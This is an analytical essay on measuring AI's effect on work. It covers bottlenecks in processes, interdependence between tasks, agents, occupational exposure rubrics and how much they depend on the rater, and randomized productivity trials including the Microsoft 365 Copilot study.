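Some simple arithmetic shows why the missing piece can matter more than the speed of the tool. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a process run *k* times faster. That share now takes *s/k* of the original total time, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The whole process therefore runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

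times faster. If AI halves the time for 40% of the work, then s = 0.4 and k = 2, and the result is

1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25.

Even if a tool instantly did the tasks that take up 40% of a job's time, the whole job would speed up by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.67. In computer science, this relationship is called Amdahl's law.

The formula so far covers only the time people spend working. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) divides the time from the start of a case to its end into processing time, when somebody is working on it, and waiting time, when nobody is. Suppose a claim needs one day of processing and then waits six days for a manager's approval, for a total of seven days. The speed-up of 1.25 would cut processing to 0.8 days and the total to 6.8 days, a reduction of less than 3%. Even if AI did all the processing instantly, the customer would still wait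 six days. Cutting the approval wait to three days, without AI, would reduce the total by 43%, to four days.

The company does save a fifth of the labour on each claim, which may be all it wanted. The tool's success depends on whether one measures staff hours or the customer's wait.

AI can sometimes shorten the wait as well. According to Lashkevich and colleagues, a case may wait because the person handling it is busy with earlier cases, has put newer ones first or is off duty, because the firm collects cases into batches, or because of something outside the process. If other desk work delays the manager, AI may free some time for approvals, but it will not help if the manager signs claims only on Fridays. AI could even lengthen the queue if faster processing sends the manager more claims each day.

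A financial services company in the *Playbook* cut the time its marketing campaigns took from seven weeks to six hours when it replaced traditional agency workflows with an AI platform and human reviewers. Faster writing alone is unlikely to explain this. Much of the seven weeks probably went on passing drafts between people, and the new process has far less of that.

### Changing one task or the whole system

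Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, built a formal model of when a firm can use AI in one task without changing the others. The firm in the model makes two decisions. In the retail example, one employee decides what to recommend to a customer and another decides what to stock. Both want the firm to do well, but the second cannot see what the first has chosen.

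Without AI, the first employee recommends the most popular product to everyone, which is the right choice with probability ρ. The second employee can predict this recommendation and so always stocks the product. The firm earns α for a right recommendation and γ for having the recommended product in stock. If it gets both right, it can earn β, which is greater than α + γ.

The firm's modularity *m*, a number from 0 to 1, determines how its two decisions pay off. In a fully modular firm (m = 1), each decision pays off separately. In a fully non-modular firm (m = 0), neither decision is worth anything unless both are right. In between, the payoff is a weighted average of these two payoffs.

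Now the first employee gets an AI tool that always predicts the right recommendation. Recommendations then vary from customer to customer, but the second employee still stocks the most popular product, which matches the recommendation only with probability ρ. The firm can fix the mismatch by having the first employee send a message, at a cost *c*, whenever the recommendation differs from the usual one.

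The table gives the expected payoffs for the invented values ρ = 0.6, α = 5, γ = 3, β = 10 and c = 1.

| | Fully modular firm | Fully non-modular firm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | ρα + γ = 6 | ρβ = 6 |
| AI in one task | α + ργ = 6.8 | ρβ = 6 |
| AI with communication | α + γ − (1 − ρ)c = 7.6 | β − (1 − ρ)c = 9.6 |

The two firms start out equal. The tool alone helps the modular firm a little and the non-modular firm not at all, but once the two employees communicate, the non-modular firm gains much more than the modular firm. The modular firm's gain from the tool alone also depends on α being larger than γ. If stocking the recommended product mattered more than choosing the right one, better but less predictable recommendations would leave the modular firm worse off.

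Amazon's online store is the paper's example of a modular business. The company can improve its recommendation engine without changing much else, because customers may buy a convenient product that is in stock even if it is not their best match. Stitch Fix, which sends customers a selection of clothes, is less modular. If a customer returns a garment, the effort of buying and shipping it was wasted, so the predictions have to guide those decisions too. An earlier draft, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level* (2020), includes a thought experiment in which Amazon predicts demand so well that it ships goods before anyone orders them. That would require a different system for deliveries and returns. By contrast, a radiology department can replace human transcription with speech recognition without changing the rest of its work, since the radiologist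 will see and correct mistakes quickly.

The model explains why the same tool can be worth little in one firm and a lot in another, but it is much less useful for judging how hard the change will be. It assumes that reorganising means sending a clear message at a known price, that employees share one goal, and that nobody loses status or a job. These assumptions leave out most of what makes agreement slow in practice. The paper is also about prediction, whereas a chatbot that only helps the clerk write letters faster won't necessarily make the clerk's decisions any less predictable to colleagues.

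### When the quality of one task affects the value of the rest

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from a different connection between tasks, in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer named this kind of production in 1993 after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* models a job as several tasks, with the worker's output equal to the quality of all of them multiplied together. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. The firm can rent a machine that performs a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then spreads the freed hours over the remaining tasks.

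Take a job with four tasks and an eight-hour day. Two hours on each task give each a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine now takes over one task at a quality of only 0.8. The worker has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 1.33. Output becomes

0.8 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 1.9.

Output has nearly doubled, although the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Output would fall if the machine's quality were below about 0.42.

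Much of this gain depends on the assumption that quality keeps rising with time. An extra forty minutes may improve a diagnosis, but it adds little to a routine signature. If the other three tasks stayed at a quality of 1, the same machine would cut output to 0.8. The argument is more plausible for jobs like radiology. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out that besides detecting abnormalities, radiologists check them against the patient's history, judge their urgency, communicate results and sign reports. A radiologist who spends less time looking for abnormalities can spend more on difficult cases.

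Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that add up tasks one by one will overstate job displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Beta is such a score, because an E1 task adds the same amount whatever the rest of the job contains. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve gradually. The blog post explains why this affects spending on complements. Suppose it costs $10 million to buy software for a task, connect it to other systems and train people to use it. A firm has much more reason to pay if this is the last task that still needs a worker than if nineteen others remain. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result by different reasoning. If people get better at one task by doing related ones, automating the first few tasks may add almost nothing to output, because workers keep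 doing some of them to stay in practice.

The first model is relevant to the insurance company if other employees need to know what the AI has done, and the second if the clerk would do the remaining tasks better with more time.

### Could agents supply what is missing?

In both models, people have to fit AI into their work. AI agents, which can carry out many steps on their own, may do some of the fitting.

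One way is to write the software. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that agents can build connections between systems, translate one database's format into another's, and repair the links when something changes. If a firm connects every pair of its systems directly, twenty systems can need up to 190 links. If each system connects once to a shared standard, twenty links are enough. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the fintech company that moved its old code within weeks is a real case of this kind. They also say their argument holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of components involved.

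Agents can also take over neighbouring steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who has to find data, analyse it and draft a report. Using AI for each step separately leaves three outputs to check, whereas an agent that does all three in a row leaves only the report. It can therefore make sense to give the agent a step that a person would do better, since interrupting the chain would add another check or a stretch of manual work. But errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only 86% of the time.

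Demirer and colleagues found patterns in existing AI use that fit this theory. AI tends to perform steps that are next to each other, and it is more likely to perform a given step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work in those where the exposed steps were scattered. Some of this clustering may occur because neighbouring steps resemble each other. The researchers partly address this by comparing similar steps in different workflows.

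Of these requirements, agents are thus most likely to remove the need for software. They can also clean and combine data, but someone still has to grant them access, and they cannot retrieve facts that exist only in an employee's memory. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reviews earlier research in which the remaining barriers include old and proprietary systems, confidentiality, governance and human oversight.

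Agents can make some redesign unnecessary. An agent that finds the data, analyses it and drafts the report changes the sequence of work without a reorganisation if one person previously did all those steps. If three people in different departments did them, a manager has to redraw their jobs. Demirer and colleagues treat redrawing jobs as a long-run change, because in the short run a firm takes its existing jobs as given.

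Agreement among people is harder for an AI agent to replace. An agent could draft a proposal that suits both the insurer and a repair garage, and reduce the number of employees whose habits have to change, but it cannot accept the proposal for the garage without the garage's authorisation.

Rules about who may decide are the least likely to disappear as technology improves. A healthcare executive told Pereira and colleagues that doctors must by law review every AI-written note, however good the notes are. Only legislators could relax that requirement, though a long record of reliable notes might persuade them to. More capable agents may also need rules that chatbots did not. While a chatbot that drafts letters needs a careful reader, an agent that pays claims needs a spending limit, a record of its actions and a person who answers for its mistakes.

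Companies take on new employees all the time without rebuilding their systems, and a sufficiently capable agent might require no more changes to software or training than an employee does. But companies already have contracts, supervisors and access rights for people, and laws settle much of who is liable for employees' errors. Many firms still have to work these things out for agents, though a firm that has done so for one agent can reuse much of the answer for the next.

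## How the dividing line moves when off-the-shelf tools improve

Whether a task needs added software depends on what the tool can already do when a worker buys it. A label such as E1 or E2 therefore describes a task paired with a particular product, and it can go out of date even if the job stays the same. In early 2023, the plain chatbot that raters had to imagine could not read a sixty-page claims file, answer a question about last month's prices or interpret a photograph of a damaged car, so they put tasks that depended on these abilities into E2 or E3. By 2026, the chatbot that came with an ordinary subscription could do all three.

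### One task under two rubrics

Market research analysts gather data on competitors and analyse their prices, sales and marketing. GPT-4 labelled this task E2 in 2023. An analyst using the chatbot of that time would have had to find the price lists, shorten them and paste them in. Finding them is much of the work, and the chatbot could not have fetched them from the web without additional software.

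In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi of MIT updated the rubric to assume that the worker has an agent that plans several steps ahead, searches the web and works in ordinary office software. The agent can look up the competitors, put their prices in a spreadsheet and draft the comparison without anyone having to build anything first. The task now scores the maximum of 1.00, and the score for the whole occupation rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

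| | Tool in the 2023 rubric | Tool in the 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | 2,000 words | No stated limit |
| Facts from the past year | Only if the user supplies them | Searches the public web |
| Office work | Returns text for the worker to copy | Edits documents and spreadsheets, manages e-mail and calendars |
| Employer's systems | No access | Whatever the worker can open in a browser with their own login |
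| Images | Separate label (E3) | Separate label (E3) |

The last row no longer matches current products. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, published by the same three researchers in May 2026, describes current systems as multimodal, meaning that they handle images as well as text. It still uses the four old classes so that people can compare the results with those of 2023. A task that a worker could speed up by uploading a scanned form can therefore still get E3 and only half credit, which understates what people can do with the tool as sold.

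The insurance clerk's claims enquiries are harder to classify. If the clerk looks up claims on a web page, the agent could log in with the clerk's credentials, find the file and draft a reply, so the task would be directly exposed. But one of the 2026 rubric's examples of E2 is a support console that pulls up live customer records. Two careful raters could disagree because one pictures the clerk using a web page and the other pictures a support console.

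The 2026 rubric also assumes that the worker already has the necessary access and permissions. In practice, an employer has to grant these, and an insurer may refuse to let an outside agent read its claims files. Part of the movement from E2 to E1 therefore comes from this assumption.

### Seven models rate the tasks again

Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. The models came from six developers and had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All seven are open-weight, so anyone can download them and repeat the ratings.

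For each pair, a model received six facts about the occupation, such as how often people in it talk face to face, and up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts. It then had to split the task into two to five steps, and the step that takes most of the worker's time determined the label. If an inspector spends a day on a building site and an hour writing the report, the task counts as inspection, even if a chatbot can write the report well.

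GPT-4 put 13.5% of tasks in E1 in 2023, and six of the seven models put in more. The share in E2 and E3 together fell from 41.4% to between 12 and 24%, depending on the model. The models also put more tasks in E0 than GPT-4 had. Better products cannot explain that increase, though they could explain why some software-dependent tasks became direct ones.

In a second set of ratings, the same models applied the 2026 rubric without the passages, the facts about the occupation or the instruction to split the task into steps. Their average task score was 0.465, a third higher than the 2023 average of 0.348. With all three included, the average fell to 0.311. So the more capable imagined tool probably raised the scores, and the stricter way of judging more than cancelled the rise.

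In their May paper, Mouchel and colleagues treat the high exposure scores that models give without evidence as inflated. Their stronger reason is that a rater who notices only the easy steps of a task will overrate its exposure. They also argue that the scores far exceed recorded use of Claude, but this is a weak reason because exposure does not depend on adoption.

### Tasks that became direct and tasks that lost credit

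An appendix to the November paper compares the 2023 and new labels of 18,203 pairs. For this comparison, Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven models' scores into one score and converted it back to a label.

| Label in 2023 | Now E0 | Now E2 or E3 | Now E1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 7,866 | 157 | 13 | 8,036 |
| Software-dependent | 3,149 | 3,117 | 1,375 | 7,641 |
| E1 | 535 | 1,099 | 892 | 2,526 |

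Of the 7,641 pairs that were software-dependent in 2023, 1,375 (18%) became direct. These are mostly research, analysis and document work, such as the market research task, reading the documents in a court case, preparing legal briefs and analysing how people use a website. The line does seem to have moved for these tasks, because browsing and office tools now do what would have required an add-on.

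More than twice as many tasks, 3,149, dropped to E0. Examples are architects observing construction work on site, lawyers presenting cases to judges and juries, and managers negotiating with unions. Mouchel and colleagues explain that GPT-4 had imagined software for such tasks, but the news and research passages behind the new ratings described no system that does them.

That explanation fits some of these tasks better than others. No software is likely to halve the time an architect spends walking round a site, so the 2023 label was probably a mistake. The wording of the new rubric may also have affected the labels. It still allows E2 where useful software is "easy to imagine", so the lack of an existing product should not by itself rule out that label. But it defines E0 as covering tasks that the chatbot alone cannot speed up enough, which is also true of every E2 task, so a model following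 the instructions could choose either label. The appendix does not separate tasks that software could never help with from tasks for which useful software has not yet been written.

The bottom row of the table shows that changes in the products cannot explain all the changes in labels. Of the 2,526 pairs labelled E1 (directly exposed) in 2023, 1,634, or 65%, received a lower label, even though the tools have not got worse. They include flight attendants announcing delays and phlebotomists explaining to patients how they will draw blood. Court reporters, whom GPT-4 had ranked among the five most directly exposed occupations, fall from 0.96 to 0.21 on the overall score. These reductions come from judging the same work differently. They outnumber the 1,375 pairs that rose from software-dependent to direct, so any estimate of how far the line has moved is uncertain.

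They also explain an apparent contradiction. Six of the seven models found more direct exposure than GPT-4 did, but the combined labels contain slightly less, 2,280 pairs against 2,526. The method of combining them is responsible. Mouchel and colleagues chose each model's weight so that the combined score would best match recorded use of Claude. Since 92% of tasks showed no such use, the fit favoured the model that gave the lowest ratings, Qwen3, which received a weight of 0.511. A pair needs a combined score of at least 0.75 to count as E1. If Qwen3 chooses E2 and every other model chooses E1, the score is

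0.511 × 0.5 + 0.489 × 1 = 0.745,

just short of the mark. Qwen3 can pull a task down to E0 in the same way. If it chooses E0 and all the others choose E2, the score is 0.489 × 0.5 = 0.245, and anything up to 0.25 counts as E0. One cautious model can thus overrule six others, and the 3,149 pairs that lost all credit might be considerably fewer under another weighting.

### How much should unbuilt software count?

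An occupation's score is its share of directly exposed tasks plus some fraction of its software-dependent tasks. That fraction is the integration weight, δ (delta):

score = E1 + δ × E2.

Setting δ to 0, 0.5 or 1 gives alpha, beta or zeta. An occupation with 20% of its tasks in E1 and 50% in E2 scores above 0.5 only when δ is above 0.6. Raising δ past 0.6 therefore moves everyone in that occupation from "not highly exposed" to "highly exposed", even though neither the work nor the technology has changed.

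Mouchel and colleagues calculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 at different weights. The first column uses GPT-4's labels from 2023, the second weights all seven new models equally, and the third uses the weights fitted to Claude use.

| δ | 2023 labels (million workers) | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
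| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the number of highly exposed workers ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, a thirteenfold difference. With the equally weighted new index, the largest figure is only 3.5 times the smallest, because fewer tasks are in the class that δ affects.

The weight δ also determines which index shows more exposure. The average score across US workers is 0.146 + 0.411δ with the old index, which uses the 2023 labels, and 0.226 + 0.165δ with the new, equally weighted index. The two are equal when δ is about a third. The new index is higher below that value because it has more direct tasks, and the old index is higher above it because it has more software-dependent tasks. A reported rise or fall in AI exposure since 2023 may therefore reflect the choice of δ more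 than a change in AI.

Mouchel and colleagues hold that data cannot settle the right weight because it reflects how much unrealised potential should count today, which depends on what the index is for. They kept the weight at one half only so that others could compare their results with those of Eloundou and colleagues.

One can reply that δ becomes an empirical quantity once someone has fixed a purpose and a time horizon. Suppose a state agency is planning training courses and wants to know which tasks AI will speed up within three years. Then δ is the share of software-dependent tasks for which working software will be in use by then. The agency may forecast this share badly, but it will be able to check its forecast in three years.

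About 18% of the pairs labeled software-dependent in 2023 were relabeled as direct by 2026, which gives a crude first estimate for δ of roughly 0.2 over three years. This figure is probably too low for the agency's purpose, since it leaves out tasks that became faster because an employer or a specialist vendor built the missing software. It is also subject to all the uncertainty about who rated the tasks and how.

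Another approach is to choose the weight whose scores correlate most strongly with recorded Claude use. Of the five values in the table, that is 0.5 for the 2023 labels, 0.25 for the fitted index and 0 for the equally weighted one. The differences are small. For the 2023 labels, the correlation is 0.640 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.630 at 0.25. The weight could also be based on the share of pairs that show any Claude use. That share is about 19% for the pairs labelled E1 in 2023 and 15% for the software-dependent pairs, and the ratio of the two gives a weight of about 0.8.

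These answers differ because they concern different things, and one company's chat records are a poor guide to software that firms build for themselves. Surveys could be a better guide. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of workers which tasks they do with generative AI, regardless of the product. If a survey also recorded whether the tool was a plain chatbot or something the employer had set up, researchers could estimate δ directly.

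Mouchel and colleagues are right that data cannot determine the purpose, and a union and a software vendor may reasonably choose different ones. But their claim is too strong if it means that every value of the weight serves a given purpose equally well. Using a single weight at all may be the larger problem. A task that needs a link to a database and a task that needs a change in the law both currently receive half credit, although the link may come this year and the legal change may take a decade.

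### Would other raters draw the same line?

Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the rubric, the raters and the instructions together, and they attribute differences from the 2023 labels only to the combination. All their new ratings use the 2026 rubric. If the same seven models had also applied the 2023 rubric, the results would have shown how much of the change came from assuming a better tool.

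Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Fairly small models had to judge what much larger ones can do, which may have made their ratings too cautious. Each model rated each task only once. The news articles are all in English and cover offices far better than building sites or hospital wards, so a low score for manual work may only mean that journalists have not written about it. Nobody outside the project checked the labels against expert judgement. During development, human annotators and larger AI models chose between old and new labels, but Mouchel and colleagues do not use the results because they had picked many cases in which their own label looked better.

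By contrast, the study by Yin and colleagues changed only the model doing the rating, and the newer models' ratings differed widely. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, while GPT-5 put them at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. On average, GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's. Yin attributes part of the increase to newer models having information about abilities that AI lacked when GPT-4 was trained, which would mean the dividing line moved without anyone deciding to move it.

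However, Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4, and it gave the lowest scores of all. According to the same newsletter, Claude's answers expressed confidence that AI can supervise people and rated both chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, whereas Gemini rated them very low. The two models seem to have interpreted the question differently. Yin and her co-authors, quoted by Northwestern University, warn that researchers cannot update exposure scores just by running an old rubric through a new model, because this introduces a systematic bias.

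The choice of rater can reverse a finding about jobs. When Yin and colleagues linked exposure to employment in US counties, the estimated effect ranged from a statistically significant loss to a small gain that could be due to chance, depending on which model supplied the scores.

Even a single model's labels can vary. In their May paper, Mouchel and colleagues changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. The model changed its label for more than 20% of pairs when it had no evidence to work from, but for fewer than 1.6% when it had the retrieved passages and step-by-step instructions. That makes the ratings much more repeatable, though they can still be consistently wrong.

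Raters do not always disagree this much. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three 2026 models judge how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries things and gets rewards for good results. The models scored each task on eight specific features, such as whether anyone can verify the result. The other two models' scores correlated with the main model's at about 0.97 for whole occupations and between 0.87 and 0.90 for single tasks. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because 44% of tasks require physical work and so scored zero. Raters may find it easier to agree about particular features of a task than about whether software is "easy to imagine". However, the models did not have to separate E1 from E2, so these results are not direct evidence that raters can do that reliably.

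Another option is to give each task a probability for each of the four labels instead of assigning it just one. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) did this with nine raters from three companies' model families. Suppose a rater gives a task a 55% probability of being E1 and a 45% probability of being E2. Under the usual rules, the task scores 1, but it would score 0.5 if the percentages were reversed. With probabilities, the scores would be 0.775 and 0.725. This prevents a borderline task from jumping between classes, though it does not settle where the border should be.

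In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to make the imagined product more concrete. They had a language model play a worker, list the steps of a task, estimate the time for each and say how much of it a chatbot would save. One task was taking dining reservations, which is much like the awkward example in the 2023 rubric. The estimated time saved was 80 to 100% under an updated rubric from other researchers, but only 0 to 25% in the worker simulation, because a chatbot without access to the waiting list or the telephone can do little more than write messages.

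Across the economy, the simulation found that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, the most important obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. Wan and colleagues considered only chatbots, and an agent that can use a restaurant's booking page might save more time. Their times are also a model's estimates, not measurements. Still, a reader who doubts an estimate can see which step it depends on, which an E1 or E2 label alone does not show.

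### Old scores in current policy work

Despite these changes in products and methods, researchers and policymakers still routinely use the 2023 scores. In *AI Exposure Scores*, published in June 2026, Lund and colleagues at Cohere Labs trace the scores through studies from universities, companies and governments between 2024 and 2026. They find that researchers have developed newer measures, but that work on policymakers' questions, such as which workers will need help, mostly still uses the 2023 scores. Those who reuse the scores often leave out the original paper's warnings.

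Lund and colleagues use an index that combines many AI benchmarks to show how old the scores are. By the time they wrote, the best models scored about 26% higher on it than GPT-4 had. Benchmark points do not convert into hours of work, so this does not mean that 26% more tasks have become exposed. The list of tasks has also changed. Since 2023, twelve quarterly updates to O\*NET have added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

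The scores are also hard to apply in other countries. A Danish study of chatbot adoption could use only occupations that matched an American category, and a British study relied on the assumption that jobs with similar titles involve similar work.

A fixed score is useful for studying whether exposed occupations lost jobs after ChatGPT appeared, because the measure should not shift with the events under study. Labels from early 2023 may suit that purpose well. The Financial Times also notes that GPT-4's scores match measured use of AI best among the four models in Yin's comparison, though the newer scores may turn out to match later use better. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, from November 2026, uses the old data carefully. Its main results rely on GPT-4's beta scores, but a supplementary analysis separates exposure that needs only a chatbot from exposure that needs added software.

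Old scores are much harder to defend as a guide to what a worker can do with today's tools. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that every score depends on its makers' assumptions, including whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends that researchers publish a range of estimates and that governments never plan retraining around one model's score.

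The choice of index affects who would get help. With the 2023 labels and a δ of one half, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. With the new index fitted to Claude use, that share falls to 0.5%, while the share among the highest-paid fifth rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Some of this shift reflects who Claude's customers are, so Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equally weighted version to anyone interested in what AI can do.

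At a δ of one half, the 2023 scores and the fitted index rank occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When only direct exposure counts, the correlation falls to 0.54. An agency may get similar lists from the two indexes of the occupations AI can affect at all, but it will get quite different lists of who can benefit from a chatbot or agent today.

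## Experiments that gave workers a tool and left the organisation alone

If a task is directly exposed, workers should get faster at it soon after they receive the tool, even if their employer changes nothing else. Researchers can test this by giving the tool to some workers at random and comparing them with the rest. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a large difference between the groups is due to one being keener or more skilled.

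Some of these trials used a plain chatbot, and others used AI built into a program such as an e-mail client. The 2023 rubric classes much of what the built-in tools do as software-dependent. If workers gain from the built-in tools as quickly as from a chatbot, learning to use the software cannot be what delays the gains from indirect exposure.

### ChatGPT and a writing assignment

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran the best-known early test, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In an online experiment, they gave 453 college-educated professionals in fields such as marketing, data analytics and human resources writing tasks suited to their occupations and an incentive to do them well. A randomly chosen half received ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, according to The Decoder. With ChatGPT, the average time for a task fell by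 40% and the quality of the texts rose by 18%.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are out of date. But the design is still close to the definition of direct exposure, because each person worked alone with a chatbot on a self-contained task, and no employer had to supply records or approve anything.

A 40% saving still misses the rubric's threshold. A task that used to take an hour would take 36 minutes, and the rubric requires 30 or less. Under a literal reading, the average result would not count as exposure, although writing text is at the top of the rubric's list of directly exposed work. But the rubric compares times at equal quality, and in the trial quality rose. Participants who aimed only for the old quality might have finished sooner. The trial therefore supports the idea of direct exposure, but it also shows how much the classification depends on where Eloundou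 and colleagues set the cut-off.

The participants could keep using the tool without an employer's programme. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), those who had received ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs two weeks later.

A newer trial suggests that time saved can be the wrong measure. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. The students with AI learned more partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Independent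 graders also preferred their essays. An office worker might likewise use the time saved on writing a report to research it further, so the report could be better but take almost as long. But the participants were students and the main outcome was learning, so the trial cannot show whether newer models would save more time than the 40% that Noy and Zhang found.

### Access does not help everyone

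*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Otis and colleagues in which entrepreneurs in Kenya received an AI support tool. The tool improved an index of business performance by 0.19 standard deviations, but only among entrepreneurs already performing above the median. The others may have been unable to tell which suggestions were good, or unable to afford to carry them out. In the writing experiment, by contrast, the tool narrowed the differences between workers.

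The results conflict for programming, which the rubric also lists as directly exposed. In research by Cui and colleagues, cited in the same report, software developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed 26% more tasks. But *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which tasks took 20% longer with AI. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what developers can do now. These developers had expected to be faster, though, which is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of time saved.

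A tool can thus improve performance on a directly exposed task without any reorganisation, but the size of the effect, and occasionally its direction, depends on who does the task. The rubric does not capture this variation because it is based on an imagined worker of average expertise.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

In an experiment like Noy and Zhang's, the researchers pick the task and the participant does nothing else. A real job mixes tasks that suit AI with many that do not, and workers have to find out for themselves which are which. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these trials to follow people through their ordinary work, covering 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024.

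The tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, the Outlook e-mail program, the Teams meeting software and other office programs. In Outlook it can summarise a long exchange, flag messages that need an answer and draft replies. In Teams it can summarise a meeting or answer a question about its last ten minutes. It can also search the messages and documents the worker has permission to open.

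At the time, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Participating firms agreed to randomly assign at least 50 of them within a larger group of suitable workers and keep that allocation for six months. The firms did not require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks. The median worker with a licence had only one close colleague who also had one. Some firms offered introductory training, but Dillon and colleagues note that in 2023 almost no company had even planned how to redesign its work around generative AI. The trial therefore comes close to testing the effect of the software without changes to the organisation.

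The researchers measured behaviour from activity logs that Microsoft's products already collected, starting several months before workers received the tool. They compared changes in these workers' habits with changes over the same period among workers at the same firm who had no licence. Using logs avoids relying on workers' own estimates of the time they saved, which can be wrong. But the logs did not include the content of any work, so the trial cannot show whether e-mails and documents got better or worse.

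Microsoft has an interest in the results. According to the disclosure in the working paper by Dillon and colleagues, three of the four authors worked for the company, which reviewed the paper for privacy concerns but left the results to the authors. *American Economic Review: Insights* has since accepted the paper. The paper also reports several findings that a vendor would be unlikely to advertise, including that meetings did not get shorter.

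More than 90% of the workers with a licence tried Copilot at least once, and the average worker used it in 41% of the weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75% of weeks. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in individual use, while earlier habits with e-mail, meetings and documents explained 12% and industry less than 5%. Dillon and colleagues could not observe what the high-use firms did differently, but they suggest training and management as possible causes. An employer may therefore influence whether people take up the tool even when it leaves the work process alone.

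### How much time workers saved on e-mail

Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on e-mail. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues estimate that access to Copilot reduced this by 1.4 hours, or 12%. For workers who used the tool, the reduction was two hours, or 17%. The researchers found no change in the time people spent on meetings or documents, or in the number of e-mail threads, meetings and documents they handled.

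Workers spent less time on e-mail from the first month through the end of the study. They replied to about as many conversations as before and no more slowly, so they did not appear to be neglecting their inboxes.

The published estimates changed several times:

| Version | Outcome | Everyone offered Copilot | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Time reading e-mail | 12 minutes less (7%) | 31 minutes less (18%) |
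| April 2025 | All time on e-mail | 1.4 hours less | 3 hours less (25%) |
| May 2025 | All time on e-mail | 1.3 hours less (11%) | 3.6 hours less (31%) |
| November 2025 | All time on e-mail | 1.4 hours less (12%) | 2 hours less (17%) |

From April onwards, the estimate for everyone offered Copilot hardly moved, while the estimate for users ranged from 2 to 3.6 hours. The way the researchers calculate the second figure explains much of this. They cannot simply compare users with non-users, because people who choose to use Copilot may differ from those who don't. Instead, they take the average effect of being offered the tool and divide it by the increase in use that the offer caused:

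effect on users = effect of the offer / increase in the share of users.

In the May estimates, a user was someone who had Copilot open for work in at least half the weeks. The published figures imply that the offer raised the share of users by about 36 percentage points, since 1.29/0.36 is roughly 3.6 hours. This calculation credits the whole saving to users, so any time saved by people who used Copilot less often, such as in a third of the weeks, inflates the figure. The November estimates imply an increase of about 70 points (1.4/0.7 = 2), so they probably use a broader definition of a user. Two hours is a safer figure to quote than 3.6, and 1.4 hours is safer still for an employer estimating the effect of a batch of licences.

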